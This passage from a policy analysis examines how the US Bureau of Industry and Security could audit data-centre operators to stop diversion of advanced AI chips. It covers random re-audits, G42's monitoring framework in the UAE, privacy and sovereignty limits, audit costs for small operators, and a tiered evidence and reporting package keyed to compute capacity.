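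BIS could copy most of that design. Operators would pay into a pool, and BIS would assign auditors by lot and rotate them every few years. BIS would also repeat a small share of the audits itself, so that its few inspectors could keep a much larger number of auditors honest. If BIS repeats 5 per cent at random, an auditor who falsifies 20 reports has about a 64 per cent chance that BIS repeats at least one of those audits. At 10 per cent, the chance rises to 88 per cent.

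The old supercomputer safeguards partly addressed the exporter's conflict of interest by giving both governments a say over the consultant. Grunewald lists manufacturers among the possible auditors, but using them would bring that conflict back. A chipmaker can usefully supply serial numbers and check signatures, but someone else should write the audit's conclusion.

BIS also has a model for an auditor's report in its connected vehicles rule, which lets importers use outside assessors. According to the version on CustomsMobile, the report should cover the assessor's methods, the documents and systems examined, the staff interviewed and a judgement on whether the company's policies work. An export audit could use the same headings and add the list of unexplained mismatches.

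In Avellar and Grunewald's compute provisioning audit, the cloud company collects the logs, calculates each customer's total and files a report twice a year. This is closer to a tax return than to an audit, which requires someone other than the company to test the figures.

### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

The best-known attempt at continuous monitoring is in the United Arab Emirates, where G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, has a system for American chips called the Regulated Technology Environment. G42 has announced an "assurance framework" that builds on this system and is tied to Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains.

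G42 describes four sets of controls in the present tense, as part of the environment:

- physical and logical access controls;
- staff screening and strict authorisation;
- continuous monitoring and logging;
- segregation of regulated systems, to keep their use within the rules.

It says that these controls align with American cybersecurity standards, including the principles of NIST SP 800-53, and that it developed the environment in close coordination with the US and UAE governments. The announcement does not specify log fields, retention periods or the number of screened staff, and it names no outside assessor.

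The rest was still a plan at the time of the announcement. G42 says it "will establish" a common operating picture, a shared, continuously updated view of where the chips are, who controls them and which uses are authorised. It promises "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean a live screen in Washington or a monthly call. It also intends to track computing use cryptographically at the "token-level", but the announcement doesn't define a token. If a token is a piece of text that a language model reads or writes, the system would show how much customers use models, but not who owns those customers.

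There is little outside confirmation that the controls work. In their 2026 paper, Avellar and Grunewald describe the assurance framework as under development. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. The authorisation suggests that officials found the plans acceptable, but it doesn't show that the controls work. The department has not published the conditions in full.

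G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. That may help G42 enforce strict rules on its staff, but it also makes comparing G42's logs with those of other Emirati companies a weaker check, because the same government can influence them all. American officials would want at least one source of evidence that G42 doesn't control, such as signed replies from the chips to a landmark server run by the United States.

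They could also test the common operating picture directly. An official on site could ask G42 to unplug one server, create a dummy administrator account and move ten chips to another customer. The official could then time how long each change takes to appear on the screen. If the server disappears within a minute but the account never shows up, the system tracks hardware but not privileges.

A live view also needs someone to watch it. BIS did not notice 99 open cases in its own system, so feeds from several hundred data centres would probably go unread unless software raised alarms and named officials had to respond to them. An operator in breach could also argue that the government saw everything for a year and never objected, so the licence should state that access to the feed does not count as approval.

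### Legal and practical limits

A carmaker may accept that an auditor knows it rents 760 chips, but not that a foreign government knows which nights it trains its driving software. Having the auditor send BIS only the total protects the customer's confidentiality and saves the operator from having to persuade every customer to accept disclosure to BIS.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a login record with a name or an IP address is normally personal data, and an operator in Ireland needs a legal ground to keep it. A legal duty can be that ground only if it comes from EU or member-state law, so an American licence condition doesn't qualify. The operator would probably have to argue that its interest in meeting the licence outweighs the users' interest in privacy. That argument is fairly convincing for records of people who can replace firmware, but less so for records of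 every engineer who submits a job. Sending the records to BIS needs a further justification. A regulator can avoid much of the problem by asking for counts and company names, and leaving people's names with an auditor in Europe.

American law limits employers' ability to treat workers differently because of citizenship or national origin, except where another law requires it. Companies have faced legal action for applying export rules too broadly. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department case about export compliance checks that demanded unnecessary documents from non-citizens. An operator doesn't need its engineers' passports to apply § 744.24. It should collect nationality only if a licence condition requires it, and only for the people the condition covers.

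The host country's sovereignty limits BIS more than the agency's own rules do. According to the inspector general, BIS arranges visits with American embassies and foreign governments, which makes surprise visits difficult. China is the hardest case. Its Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval, and in 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz, an American due diligence firm, and detained five employees. An operator there could sign a licence and promise records that it cannot lawfully hand over. BIS should ask for evidence of the Chinese government's approval before the chips ship, because it loses most of its leverage afterwards.

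Pooling logs creates its own security risk. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share usage information, as banks do to detect fraud, because a customer can split its work among several providers. The reasoning is sound, but a database listing every large cluster, its customers and its administrators would be very valuable to spies. Governments cannot assume they will keep such files safe. In a breach discovered in 2015, hackers stole records on about 21.5 million people, including background checks, from the US Office of Personnel Management. A shared database would need only the customer's ultimate parent, the capacity in TPP, the dates and the provider, so it should exclude administrators' names and screening files.

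The cost of an audit to small operators depends mainly on fixed costs. Grunewald's percentages imply a price of about $50,000 a chip. No market for these audits exists yet, so suppose a full audit of accounts, customers and usage costs $150,000 a year. For the 2,048 chips in Johor, that is about 0.15 per cent of the purchase price each year. For an operator with 64 chips, it is 4.7 per cent, which could eliminate its profit. If a regulator makes no allowance for size, small operators may leave the market or sell to larger ones.

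### The case for strict evidence and the case for light duties

Supporters of strict evidence requirements point to the scale of smuggling. Grunewald cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that smugglers likely took more than 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, and notes that some smugglers are confident enough to give interviews. Supporters argue that the present system relies on paperwork from people with strong incentives to lie, while inspections would cost a tiny fraction of the chips' value. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, urged Congress to grant the full budget increase requested for BIS. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that penalties before the Trump administration were "anemic" and that officials were rubber-stamping licences, even for sensitive technologies (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*).

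The November 2026 rule strengthened this side. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang. Congress may go further through the defence bill.

Supporters of light duties generally object to uncertainty and delay rather than defend smuggling. Timura and Toussaint blame long licensing delays for disrupted supply chains, lost sales and trouble bringing in foreign employees. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) also criticises BIS's reduced engagement with industry and proposes steps to keep the burden manageable. A company facing larger fines with less guidance may collect far too much data, or turn away lawful customers because their names sound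 Chinese.

The new rule makes legal claims that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. It also leaves open how to count several restricted customers, and an operator can't design a compliant report until BIS settles that.

The strict and light sides are partly talking about different evidence. Chip counts, ownership and capacity address most of the failures that worry the strict side, and they reveal relatively little about anyone's business. The light side's concerns about privacy and trade secrets apply mainly to session contents, job names and staff files. So a regulator can be strict about the first group while showing restraint with the second. Someone who mainly fears a small military project will still want session contents, because a capacity report won't reveal such a project. But without a tip, collecting every customer's sessions would be a poor way to find it.

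### A graded package

The package below synthesizes the evidence in the earlier sections, and no regulator has adopted it. BIS would assign the outside auditors and pay them from a pool. Its own inspectors would repeat some audits and handle serious suspicions.

| When | Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep always | Inventory by serial number, with every arrival, move and removal | Nobody can reliably rebuild it later |
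| Keep always | History of accounts, groups, roles and chip pools at every layer | A yearly list misses short-lived privileges |
| Keep always | Start, end, chip model and quantity of each allocation | The peak total depends on them |
| Keep always | Customer ownership files, with a source and date for each fact | The auditor must know who owned a customer on a given day |
| Keep always | Session records, for five years for administrators and one year for ordinary users | Administrators can do the most damage, and the shorter period limits the exposure of everyone else |
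| Keep always | Hourly log hashes, held by an outside custodian | They expose later edits at very little cost |
| Report twice a year | Chips by model and site, with losses and repairs | A missing batch comes to light within months |
| Report twice a year | All restricted customers during the period, and others above 1,000,000 TPP, with ultimate parents, dates and peak capacity | Small restricted customers can add up to a breach, while other small customers matter much less |
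| Report twice a year | Number of people with host-level privileges, and how many lack screening | BIS can spot a problem without receiving names |
| Produce on request | Administrators' names and screening files | The auditor needs them to match people to accounts, but BIS seldom does |
| Produce on request | Bills, power readings and details of links between sites | They test the operator's own figures |
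| Produce on request | Session records for stated dates | They test conditions on where users connect from |
| Open only on suspicion | One customer's commands, file transfers and job names | They can show misuse but reveal a lot about the business |
| Open only on suspicion | Code, training data and models | Capacity checks never need them, and a leak could ruin the customer |

About 63 H100 chips add up to 1,000,000 TPP. If a licence names the permitted customers, as the Johor licence does, the report should list every customer, whatever its size. The operator should also report a change in a customer's parent company within ten days of learning of it, because a half-yearly report could arrive long after a takeover like Orchid's.

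"Suspicion" needs a definition, or officials will apply it too broadly. A workable definition would require a written reason that identifies the customer, the dates and the specific problem, such as chips with no usage record or a credible report from an employee. The auditor would examine the evidence first and give officials only what bears on that problem. Missing logs should also count as grounds for suspicion.

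The duties should grow with the site's total capacity, including that of linked sites, and with its risk. A site counts as higher risk if it is in a country where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, if resellers rent a large share of its chips, if restricted customers use more than half of the permitted capacity, or if the last audit left a serious gap unexplained.

| Total capacity | Ordinary risk | Higher risk |
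|---|---|---|
| Up to 12,000,000 TPP (757 H100s) | Keep the records and report once a year | Report twice a year, with a remote check of some chips |
| From there to 160,000,000 TPP (about 10,000 H100s) | Report twice a year, with an outside audit every two years | Yearly audit, with a short-notice visit |
| Above 160,000,000 TPP | Report twice a year, with a yearly audit | Audit every six months, with continuous location signals from the chips |

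Operators in the lowest tier don't have to pay for a full audit unless something looks wrong, because an operator with 757 H100s in total can't exceed the threshold in § 744.24 by itself, even if every customer is Chinese. They keep the same records as everyone else because they may still breach a licence condition. The line at 160,000,000 TPP is a judgement, and BIS should move it as chips get faster.

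A higher-risk site should return to ordinary duties after two clean audits in a row, unless its location or customers still justify the stricter ones. This would give operators a reason to cooperate. BIS has a history of leaving checks open for years, which suggests that it needs deadlines as much as operators do. It should have to answer each half-yearly report within 60 days, by accepting it or sending questions.
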